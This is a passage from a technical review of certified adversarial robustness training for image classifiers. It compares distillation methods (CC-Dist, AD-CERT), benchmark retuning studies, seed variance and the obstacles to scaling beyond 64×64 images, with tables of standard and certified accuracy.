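The teacher gave other losses similar gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. It raised the standard accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 3.1 points and their certified accuracy by about one point, though the certified gains clearly exceeded the noise only for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP showed no reliable gains, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit there.

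Several single-run tests at 2/255 show which parts of CC-Dist matter:

| Change to CC-Dist | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Match features on the unaltered image only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Match output scores instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| Match features one layer earlier | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Teacher with ordinary training | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |

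The second row suggests that the interval from a to b is not essential at this radius, since plain feature matching works as well. The teacher's robustness matters more. An ordinary teacher raised the student's standard accuracy just as much but lowered its certified accuracy below CC-IBP's.

Verification accounts for part of the computation. De Palma estimates from 500 images that certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for CC-Dist and 20 hours for CC-IBP.

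### AD-CERT: copying a teacher's probabilities

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher differently. Their method, AD-CERT, starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the loss at the attacked image with a comparison of output probabilities. A network turns its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and scaling the results so that they add up to 1. If the teacher gives class i the probability pᵢ on the unaltered image, and the student gives it qᵢ on the attacked image, the loss is

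(1 − α) · Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) + α · L_IBP

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The attack targets the student. The method does not use the teacher with the interval bounds, which is the main difference from CC-Dist.

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher gives the true one a probability of 0.8. If the student gives it 0.6 on the attacked image, the divergence is 0.09, and the usual adversarial loss, which depends only on the true class, is 0.51. If the student gives it 0.95, the divergence is 0.14 and the adversarial loss is 0.05. The adversarial loss keeps falling as the student's margin, the difference between its two logits, grows, but the divergence is smallest at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and rises beyond that. Melis and colleagues argue that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier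 to train on, though they don't measure smoothness.

In the second case the divergence is higher than the adversarial loss, and it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the worst-case loss. AD-CERT therefore does not meet the definition of an expressive loss, but it still behaves like an expressive loss. Melis and colleagues used it to train networks on TinyImageNet with eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

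In AD-CERT, the student has to match the teacher on attacked images. In a test without the IBP loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unaltered images had only 30.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 72.4%. A student trained to match them on attacked images reached 73.6%. Matching on unaltered images was enough in CC-Dist because the CC-IBP loss already includes an attack, whereas AD-CERT uses an attack only when comparing the student with the teacher.

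AD-CERT reached 79.2% standard and 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 40.1% and 28.2% on TinyImageNet. Both certified accuracies are slightly above the previous best for ReLU networks. The lead over methods without a teacher is small, since MTL-IBP had already reached 64.4% and 27.7% certified accuracy when Mao, Balauca and Vechev retuned it in their CTBench library. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy averaged 35.8% over three runs, well below SortNet's 40.4%.

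### Two measurements of CC-Dist

Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist in CTBench, with the same teachers and verifier as for AD-CERT. Their CC-Dist results differ sharply from De Palma's. The table shows the networks from each paper's main comparison next to the re-run.

| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT standard | AD-CERT certified | CC-Dist standard, own paper | CC-Dist certified, own paper | CC-Dist standard, re-run | CC-Dist certified, re-run |
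|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 81.55% | 64.60% | 81.04% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 54.32% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 43.78% | 27.88% | 43.79% | 23.57% |

The re-run's certified accuracy was 4.8 points lower than the original's at 2/255 and 4.3 points lower on TinyImageNet. The 64.60% comes from a single run, but De Palma's six runs average 64.43%, so a lucky run doesn't explain the gap. Standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed. Under AutoAttack, the original scored 70.7% and the re-run 70.0% at 2/255, and they scored 32.3% and 32.7% on TinyImageNet. The two versions of CC-Dist are about equally accurate and equally hard to attack, but a verifier could prove less of the re-run's robustness.

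Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. They gave every method the settings they chose for AD-CERT. The most important settings, α and the penalty on large weights, match De Palma's, so they regard the teacher as the main remaining difference. De Palma trained a series of teachers and kept the one that produced the best student, while Melis and colleagues mostly used ready-made networks from CTBench. They tested four teachers, but only at 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 34.8%. That one-point range is too small to explain a gap of almost five points, though the teacher's effect could be larger at 2/255.

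The two papers also use different verifiers. De Palma allowed up to 600 seconds per image in one branch-and-bound program, and Melis and colleagues allowed 400 seconds for branch and bound in another. With networks this loosely constrained, many images can be settled only by a long search, so the choice of program may affect the results, but neither paper separates its effect from that of the teacher.

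In the original papers, AD-CERT leads CC-Dist by 0.5 points at 2/255 and 0.3 on TinyImageNet, about a tenth of the change in CC-Dist's results when the set-up changed. CC-Dist's lead in standard accuracy, 1.4 to 3.7 points in the original papers, is more dependable because it also appears in the re-run.

Results also conflict on what to copy from the teacher. In De Palma's test, matching output scores was worse than matching features, while Melis and colleagues found the reverse for certified accuracy. However, their score-matching losses differ. De Palma matched the mixed margins, which include interval bounds, after heavily smoothing the probabilities. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT matches unsmoothed probabilities only at the attacked image.

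Both kinds of student remain well behind their teachers in standard accuracy. AD-CERT's students trailed by 6.7 points on TinyImageNet, 9.5 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 19.9 at 8/255. A stronger teacher did not help in the one experiment that tried it. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with an 18-layer residual network that was almost four points more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images, but the student's standard accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.0% and its certified accuracy from 27.4% to 26.1%. De Palma thinks this may be because the new teacher had trained for only 30 passes over the data, compared with 100 for the old one.

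## 2024 to 2026: retuning shows where progress stopped

Many older comparisons are as fragile as the one between AD-CERT and CC-Dist, because researchers usually copied rivals' published figures instead of retraining the networks. Two studies, from 2024 and 2026, retrained the main methods under common conditions. The older methods did considerably better than their published figures, and the newer ones had almost no lead left on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

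### One code base for all the methods

CTBench, which Mao and colleagues released in 2024, trains CNN7 with every method in one codebase and certifies every network with MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, they searched a small grid of settings, including the penalty on large weights, the training radius and the balance between robust and ordinary loss. Networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they looked for a weight penalty that made training and test accuracy roughly equal.

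CTBench also corrected batch normalization by using the current batch's mean and variance for both the robust and the ordinary loss. Some earlier programs used running averages from past batches for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch for the ordinary loss. The two losses were then computed on slightly different networks, and combining them worked badly.

The table gives certified accuracy as first published and as retrained in CTBench.

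| Method | CIFAR-10 2/255, published | CTBench | CIFAR-10 8/255, published | CTBench | TinyImageNet 1/255, published | CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% | 17.87% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 61.56% | 61.27% | 35.10% | 35.25% | 20.82% | 21.58% |
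| STAPS | 62.98% | 64.21% | 34.65% | 35.11% | 22.16% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

The two oldest methods gained the most, about three points each at 2/255 and two to four on TinyImageNet. On MNIST at 0.3, the lead of the best newer method over IBP shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. Because Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, some of the gains came with lower standard accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.6%, and MTL-IBP's from 80.1% to 78.8%.

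CTBench's search was systematic but narrow. On TinyImageNet it kept SABR's original box size, λ = 0.4, although De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with λ = 0.01. SABR's 20.96% in CTBench is therefore weak evidence about the method.

### Searching for a front

Kaulen and colleagues objected to comparing methods at a single setting. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so two papers that report different trade-offs may each appear to beat the other. They compared Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on the front if no other setting tried gives more of one accuracy without giving less of the other.

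They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP automatically. In each trial, a program chose a value for every setting at once, trained CNN7 and measured both accuracies. A statistical model used all the earlier trials to predict the results of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the program next tried the settings expected to improve the front most. They ran three separate searches of 100 trials for each method and benchmark. The search ranges were wide and included choices that earlier authors had dismissed.

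Running branch and bound on every trial would have taken far too much compute, so the search used certified accuracy from interval and linear bounds as a stand-in. α,β-CROWN then ran only on the networks on the resulting front, with 1,000 seconds per image. At 8/255, the stand-in's ranking of the networks on each front almost matched the final ranking from α,β-CROWN. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33 over ten networks. MTL-IBP depends heavily on branch and bound at this radius, so the search may have missed some of its best settings.

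### The stall at 8/255

The table shows three networks from each method's front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 56.87%, 32.83% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 58.12%, 31.55% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
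| MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 55.03%, 34.72% | 51.87%, 35.74% |

When Kaulen and colleagues merged the four fronts into one, every method remained on it. IBP and CROWN-IBP were at the end with high standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP were at the end with high certified accuracy, where MTL-IBP leads IBP by 0.4 points. They conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

The IBP in this comparison is closer to the 2018 recipe than to the 2021 one. Gowal and colleagues mixed the certified loss with the ordinary loss, later authors dropped the mixture, and the search brought it back. In the IBP network that reached 35.35% certified accuracy, about 46% of the weight was on the ordinary loss at the end of training, and the training radius was almost one and a half times the test radius. This makes it similar to MTL-IBP without the attack. The small difference between the two is consistent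 with De Palma and colleagues' finding that removing the attack from CC-IBP lowers certified accuracy by only about two points at this radius.

A better verifier would not help much. In CTBench, 36.02% of the test images survived attacks on the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, and MN-BaB certified 35.41%, which leaves at most about 0.6 points to gain. Mao and colleagues also compared which images six certified networks failed on. At 8/255, all six failed on the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, compared with an expected 766 if they had failed independently. They suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, and that training might do better by starting with the easier ones.

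The retuned figures at 8/255 may be slightly low. Kaulen and colleagues checked their code by retraining networks with published settings. With interval or linear bounds, their version of De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network certified 32.33%, against 34.64% in the original, and their IBP network was 1.3 points below Shi and colleagues'. They also trained on batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, although their early tests had shown that this hurt results. But no ReLU network has passed 36% on this benchmark, so the stall doesn't depend on their code. SortNet's 40.4% suggests that the limit comes more from these networks and losses than from the images.

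### Small radii: the newer methods were under-tuned

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the merged fronts contain only SABR and MTL-IBP. SABR is better at high standard accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin at 2/255 and a larger one on TinyImageNet.

| Benchmark | Method | Original paper | CTBench | Retuned by Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52%, 53.97% | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
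| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85%, 20.46% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56%, 26.09% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Retuning SABR without changing the method raised its certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by more than eight points over the original paper and its standard accuracy by almost twelve. This required a far smaller box than anyone had tried, with λ = 0.002. MTL-IBP's best α on TinyImageNet was 0.001, but CTBench had tested nothing below 0.01. For both methods, the search also chose a larger training radius and a stronger attack. Tuning one setting at a time had missed these combinations because the settings interact, although for MTL-IBP at 8/255, varying α alone did about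 as well as the full search.

Retuning the older methods removes part of the 2026 teacher methods' lead. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reached 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy, and the retuned SABR beats it on both without a teacher. CC-Dist, at 43.78% and 27.88%, still has higher standard accuracy than every retuned SABR network of similar certified accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT's 65.08% is half a point above the best retuned MTL-IBP network. Nobody has run a search of this size on the teacher methods, so their results may improve too. Melis and colleagues raised AD-CERT's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet by half a point, from 27.68%, by tuning only the weight of the robust loss. That gain is as large as AD-CERT's entire lead over MTL-IBP in CTBench.

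### Tuning on the test images

For nearly all these results, researchers chose the settings by their performance on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, to keep their figures comparable, but they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a random fifth of the training images, held back from training, to choose the settings. They used the test images only to evaluate the chosen networks. The resulting fronts were strictly worse for all four methods at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255.

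De Palma and colleagues had found almost no such effect for CC-IBP at 2/255. The two results are compatible because De Palma and colleagues chose among a handful of values of α, whereas a search with 300 trials has many more chances to find settings that happen to suit the test images. If the networks in the cleaner search trained only on the remaining four fifths of the images, the smaller training set also explains part of the gap. The best result from a larger search is a less reliable estimate of performance on new images, so the retuned MTL-IBP's 64.6% and 30.7% are probably somewhat too high.

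### Luck in the training seed

The random seed determines a network's starting weights, the order of its training images and the random starting points of the attacks used in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% standard accuracy. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of the first 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. On a task of finding frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

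Le and Cao compared these spreads with the largest gain they could find in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced CROWN-IBP, COLT and SABR. The gains ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao concluded that the reported improvements are probably unconvincing.

The comparison is unfair to certified training because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. Such networks lose their certificates abruptly as the radius grows. Here the average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A difference between networks of only 0.001 in the radius they can withstand, a quarter of a brightness step, would produce the whole spread. Certified training fixes the radius in advance and increases the margins at that radius. Across three seeds in CTBench, the standard deviation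 of certified accuracy was between 0.1 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 or less on MNIST.

Le and Cao's advice still applies where the gains are small. The table gives CTBench's averages over three seeds at 8/255.

| Method | Certified accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| SABR | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| TAPS | 34.89% | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.32% | 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.23% | 0.18 |

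The five methods are within half a point of each other, and SABR's average is slightly below IBP's. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers report the best of three runs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of three is on average about a quarter of a point above the mean, which is as large as most of the advances claimed at this radius. But at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the gaps between IBP and the newer methods are many times the spread between runs.

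### Certified accuracy by year

The table collects the certified accuracies of the main methods on the three benchmarks, all with ReLU networks.

| Year | Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.0% | – |
| 2020 | COLT | 60.5% | 27.5% | – |
| 2021 | IBP, Shi and colleagues | 52.9% | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| 2022 | SABR | 62.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
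| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 63.2% | 35.4% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | STAPS in CTBench | 64.2% | 35.1% | 22.3% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP in CTBench | 64.4% | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 65.1% | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 64.6% | 35.7% | 30.7% |

At 8/255, certified accuracy rose by three points between 2019 and 2021 and by less than one point in the next five years. The 2019 figure needed an extra adversarial loss, without which the network certified about 27%. At 2/255, most of the rise came with COLT in 2020, and the next six years added 4.6 points. Only TinyImageNet improved steadily, from 17.9% to 30.7% in five years.

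### Ideas, tuning and verifiers

The retuned fronts roughly show how much the main idea since 2020, mixing attacks into the interval loss, helps. The table compares the highest certified accuracy among methods that use attacks with the highest among methods that don't, first with the published figures and then with Kaulen and colleagues' tuning for both.

| Benchmark | Without attacks | With attacks | Published lead | Lead after equal tuning |
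|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP | 9.3 points | 3.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | MTL-IBP | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP | 8.2 points | 8.5 points |

At 2/255, more than half of the newer methods' apparent advance disappears once CROWN-IBP gets the same tuning and verifier. On TinyImageNet they keep their full lead, because tuning helped old and new methods about equally. On MNIST at 0.3 there is no lead, with retuned IBP certifying 94.00% and MTL-IBP 93.73%.

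Stronger verifiers account for much of CROWN-IBP's recovery. Its published certified accuracy at 2/255 was 54.0%, which rose to 58.2% when Müller and colleagues certified an existing network with MN-BaB. Retuning and the move to CNN7 then raised it to 60.9%. CTBench's results allow a similar split for IBP. Shi and colleagues' network reached 52.9% with the bounds used in training, while Mao and colleagues' network reached 54.2% with intervals and 56.0% with MN-BaB. Tuning and code thus added about 1.4 points, and the verifier added 1.8.

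For the newer methods, this kind of split makes no sense. The next table shows CTBench networks at 2/255, each certified in three ways.

| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Survives attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

MTL-IBP does far worse than IBP when the networks are verified with intervals or linear bounds. It leads only when they are verified with branch and bound, so its lead cannot be divided between the training and the verifier. However, the choice among strong verifiers seems to matter little. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL, the verifier from De Palma's group, on the same CIFAR-10 networks, and their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

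Tuning and code are also hard to separate. Mao and colleagues' change to batch normalization made it possible to mix the robust and ordinary losses, which created a new setting to tune. In their one example, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published figure was 93.10%. The same settings in their code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, which suggests the code made almost no difference in this case. The difference was much larger with CNN5 and settings carried over from CNN7, where IBP certified 92.88% in Mao and colleagues' code and 81.81% in De Palma and colleagues' code. For MTL-IBP the gap was only one point. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' program came within about a point of the published figures for IBP, CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP. How much the code matters seems to depend on the method, the network and the radius, and no study has varied the code while tuning each version separately.

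## Why the line stopped at 64×64 images and small networks

Certified accuracy rose most steadily on TinyImageNet. The hardest benchmark in the main papers is ImageNet64, which has images of the same size but 1,000 classes instead of 200. The best certified accuracy there is about 14%.

### The ImageNet64 record

Gowal and colleagues certified the first network on this dataset in 2019, at a radius of 1/255, which later papers have kept. The network was a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with ten layers and ten times the usual number of filters. Its certified accuracy was 6.13% on 10,000 validation images, compared with 0.1% for always predicting the same class. The table shows the later results that De Palma lists. The results for the two 2026 networks are averages over six runs.

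| Year | Method | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | IBP | 15.96% | 6.13% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 16.23% | 8.73% |
| 2023 | SABR, retuned | 20.33% | 12.39% |
| 2023 | Exp-IBP | 22.73% | 13.30% |
| 2026 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 13.56% |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |

SortNet, the leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, reached only 9.54%. These figures come from somewhat different tests. The 2020 test used only the central 56×56 pixels of each image and certified with intervals alone, while De Palma used all 50,000 validation images and branch and bound with up to 600 seconds per image. The first two networks were wide residual networks and the rest were CNN7, so certified accuracy more than doubled without added depth.

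Since 2023, most of the gain has been in standard accuracy, which rose by 8.3 points from SABR to CC-Dist, while certified accuracy rose by 1.7 points. The share of correctly classified images that could also be certified fell from 61% with SABR to 49% with CC-Dist.

De Palma's comparison, which takes the best published figure for each method, ends at ImageNet64, and so do the papers that set the earlier records. So none of the bound-propagation methods that held the record has a reported certified accuracy against ℓ∞ changes on full-size (224×224) ImageNet photographs. This doesn't rule out that some verifier could handle a network for such photographs, or that other kinds of certificate could work on them.

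### What certification takes from a small network

De Palma trained the teacher with PGD on ImageNet64, using the same architecture as the certified student, so comparing the two shows what a network loses through certified training. The student in this comparison is the first of the six CC-Dist runs.

| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 40.30% | 28.17% |
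| Under AutoAttack | 25.34% | 17.87% |
| Certified, all 50,000 images | not measured | 13.96% |
| Certified, first 500 images | 0.0% | 5.6% |

On ImageNet64, the student's standard accuracy is 12 points below its teacher's, compared with a gap of 3.4 points on TinyImageNet at the same radius. CNN7 can therefore represent a much more accurate classifier of these images than certified training produces. Over-regularization is a demonstrated cause of the low ImageNet64 figures, and it seems to do more harm there than on TinyImageNet.

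De Palma had already relaxed the training by lowering α for CC-IBP on this dataset from 0.05, the value used in the 2023 work, to 0.005, the smallest value he tried before certified accuracy began to fall.

Part of the error arises because CNN7 is a weak network for 1,000 classes. Even the teacher, which has no interval loss, misclassifies almost 60% of the images, so regularization isn't the whole explanation. In ordinary training, a deeper or larger network would usually help, but certified training gains little from either.

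### Depth and width

The best evidence on network size comes from Mao and colleagues and their tightness measure, which is 1 when IBP is exact. For a network without ReLUs, the true output width and the width that IBP computes both have a simple formula. If the layers have weights W₁ to W_L and every input has radius ε, the output radii are

true: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The true radius is calculated by multiplying the weights before taking absolute values, so a positive and a negative path from the same pixel can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. In the two-pixel example, the true radius of the margin is 1 and IBP's is 2, so the tightness is 0.5.

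IBP is exact for such a network only if all the paths from any one input to any one output have the same sign. In a two-layer network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the combined weights free, because the signs in one row and one column determine the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 out of 100.

Random weights are far from meeting the condition. A sum of n products with random signs grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For two random layers with n units between them, the tightness is therefore about √(π/2n), or 0.056 for n = 500. With L layers, it is at most this number to the power ⌊L/2⌋. A seven-layer linear network with 500 units per layer starts with intervals more than 5,000 times too wide. With 50 layers, the factor is at least about 10³¹.

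Shi and colleagues' initialization keeps the intervals from growing between layers, but it doesn't make the IBP bounds tighter, because rescaling the weights changes the true width and the IBP width by the same factor. Mao and colleagues measured the same decline in tightness as untrained ReLU networks get deeper and wider.

Training then has to recover the lost tightness. In a small CIFAR-10 network, IBP training raised it to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. The tighter networks were less accurate, though at radii of 0.01 and above they had higher certified accuracy. At 0.005 and below, the regularization reduced both standard and certified accuracy. The ImageNet64 radius, 1/255 or about 0.004, is in this lower range, although nobody has repeated the test on that dataset.

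Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though a deeper network can represent more functions and so should do at least as well on the training images. Tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that, which suggests that the deeper networks needed stronger regularization to keep their intervals usable. The experiment used only plain IBP training and interval certificates, so it doesn't show where the peak would be for networks trained with MTL-IBP and certified with branch and bound.

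Increasing the width worked better. Training accuracy kept rising from half to 16 times the width of CNN7, though by less at each step. The gains on test images were small. The table gives certified accuracy for the standard CNN7 and for one twice as wide, which has about four times as many weights.

| Benchmark | Method | CNN7 | Twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
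| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that the extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 lost 0.2 points. The largest gain is 1.2 points, which they argue is comparable to several years of progress in training methods. That is true, but it reflects how slowly the methods improved as much as how much width helped.

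Kaulen and colleagues repeated their automatic search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a five-layer network, a nine-layer network and CNN7 in narrow and wide versions. The wide CNN7 did very well across the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. The other networks they name among the best trade-offs are the standard CNN7 and, for two methods, one five-layer network. They do not name the nine-layer network. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

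De Palma trained an 18-layer residual network with CC-Dist at the same radius and got 74.0% standard accuracy, compared with 81.6% for CNN7. Under adversarial training on TinyImageNet, the 18-layer design had been almost four points better than CNN7. So the extra depth that helped in adversarial training seems to hurt in certified training. De Palma tuned the settings much more for CNN7, though, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. His branch-and-bound program also couldn't process the residual network, so he certified it with CROWN alone. Researchers who try other architectures therefore lose their strongest verifier unless they switch programs.

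Depth has therefore been shown to be an obstacle to enlarging networks trained with interval bounds, at least on CIFAR-10. Widening them works, but it brings small gains for a lot of computation.

### Classes and input size

Comparing TinyImageNet with ImageNet64 gives a rough test of how the number of classes affects certified training, because ImageNet64 has more classes but the image size and radius are the same. From TinyImageNet to ImageNet64, CC-Dist's certified accuracy falls by about half, from 27.6% to 14.1%, and its standard accuracy falls from 43.9% to 28.6%. The teachers' standard accuracy falls less, from 47.2% to 40.3%. The datasets also differ in their images and in the number of training examples per class, so the extra classes may not account for the whole drop.

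Having 1,000 classes no longer makes training much slower, because the weighted averages need only one attack per image, unlike TAPS. But De Palma widened CNN7's last hidden layer from 512 to 1,024 units for ImageNet64, so that the network would have more features than classes.

No experiment isolates the effect of input size, and the reasons to expect larger images to be harder are all theoretical. A 224×224 photograph has 12 times as many values as a 64×64 image, and the effect of many small changes adds up, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained. Mao and colleagues add a result on narrow layers. Suppose images with d values vary along only k directions. A linear layer with k units can store such an image, and a second layer can rebuild it exactly. But a box around the image grows as it passes through these layers. For k = 100, random directions and very large d, the smallest box around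 the rebuilt values has about 8 times the original radius, and IBP's box has about 64 times. A box is guaranteed to pass through unchanged only if the layer is as wide as the image, which for a 224×224 photograph means 150,528 units. But a classifier doesn't have to rebuild its input, so the result shows only that intervals lose precision in narrow layers.

CNN7 also scales poorly to large images because of its first fully connected layer. On CIFAR-10, this layer has 32,768 inputs and 512 units, so it holds 16.8 million of the network's 17.2 million weights. With the same convolutions, a 224×224 image would give it 1.6 million inputs and 822 million weights. Ordinary image classifiers avoid this by shrinking the image further inside the network or by averaging over positions before the last layer. Intervals can pass through both operations, so a redesigned network could avoid the problem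 too.

### The cost of verification

Branch and bound takes more computation than training at this scale. De Palma measured about 90 hours on one GPU to train the CC-Dist student on ImageNet64, plus 30 hours for its teacher. He estimated that verifying the student on the validation set would take 336 hours, and a CC-IBP network 217 hours. Both estimates extrapolate from the first 500 images, which are unusually hard to certify. The student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on them and 13.96% on the full set, so the true times could be quite different.

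Searching for good settings multiplies this work. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks on their front for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours on the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the same networks on the fronts. That is a saving of about six or seven times in these two examples, though they describe it as more than ten. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get the same fronts.

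The computation needed for verification slows research in this field, but three facts suggest that it isn't what keeps the line at 64×64 pixels. First, the ImageNet64 student's accuracy under AutoAttack is 17.87%, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 3.9 points. Second, researchers can verify a sample instead of the whole test set, as De Palma did with the teachers. Third, the 2020 record didn't need branch and bound.

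Verifiers have also moved beyond networks like CNN7. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a benchmark named after VGG16, a classifier for 224×224 photographs, and one named after vision transformers. The developers of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, entered it in every benchmark. It can therefore process such networks, though entering a benchmark doesn't mean solving it, and a competition question about one image is a much smaller task than measuring certified accuracy on a whole dataset. The rules cap each benchmark's time limits at six hours in total, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes per question if there are 100 questions. The competition also has a benchmark called "challenging certified training", so networks from this line still serve as hard cases.

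### Training data

A shortage of training images could explain some of the low accuracy on the smaller datasets. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted. The penalties on large weights that De Palma used for CC-IBP are consistent with this, because they are heavier when there are fewer images per class.

| Dataset and radius | Training images per class | Weight penalty |
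|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5,000 | 0.000003 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | about 1,280 | 0.00001 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 500 | 0.00005 |

Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the radius differs between them. More direct evidence exists for 1-Lipschitz networks, the family that includes SortNet. De Palma cites a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues, which found that adding artificially generated images to the training set improves these networks. SortNet's lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 grows with such data. De Palma did not try generated images with bound propagation.

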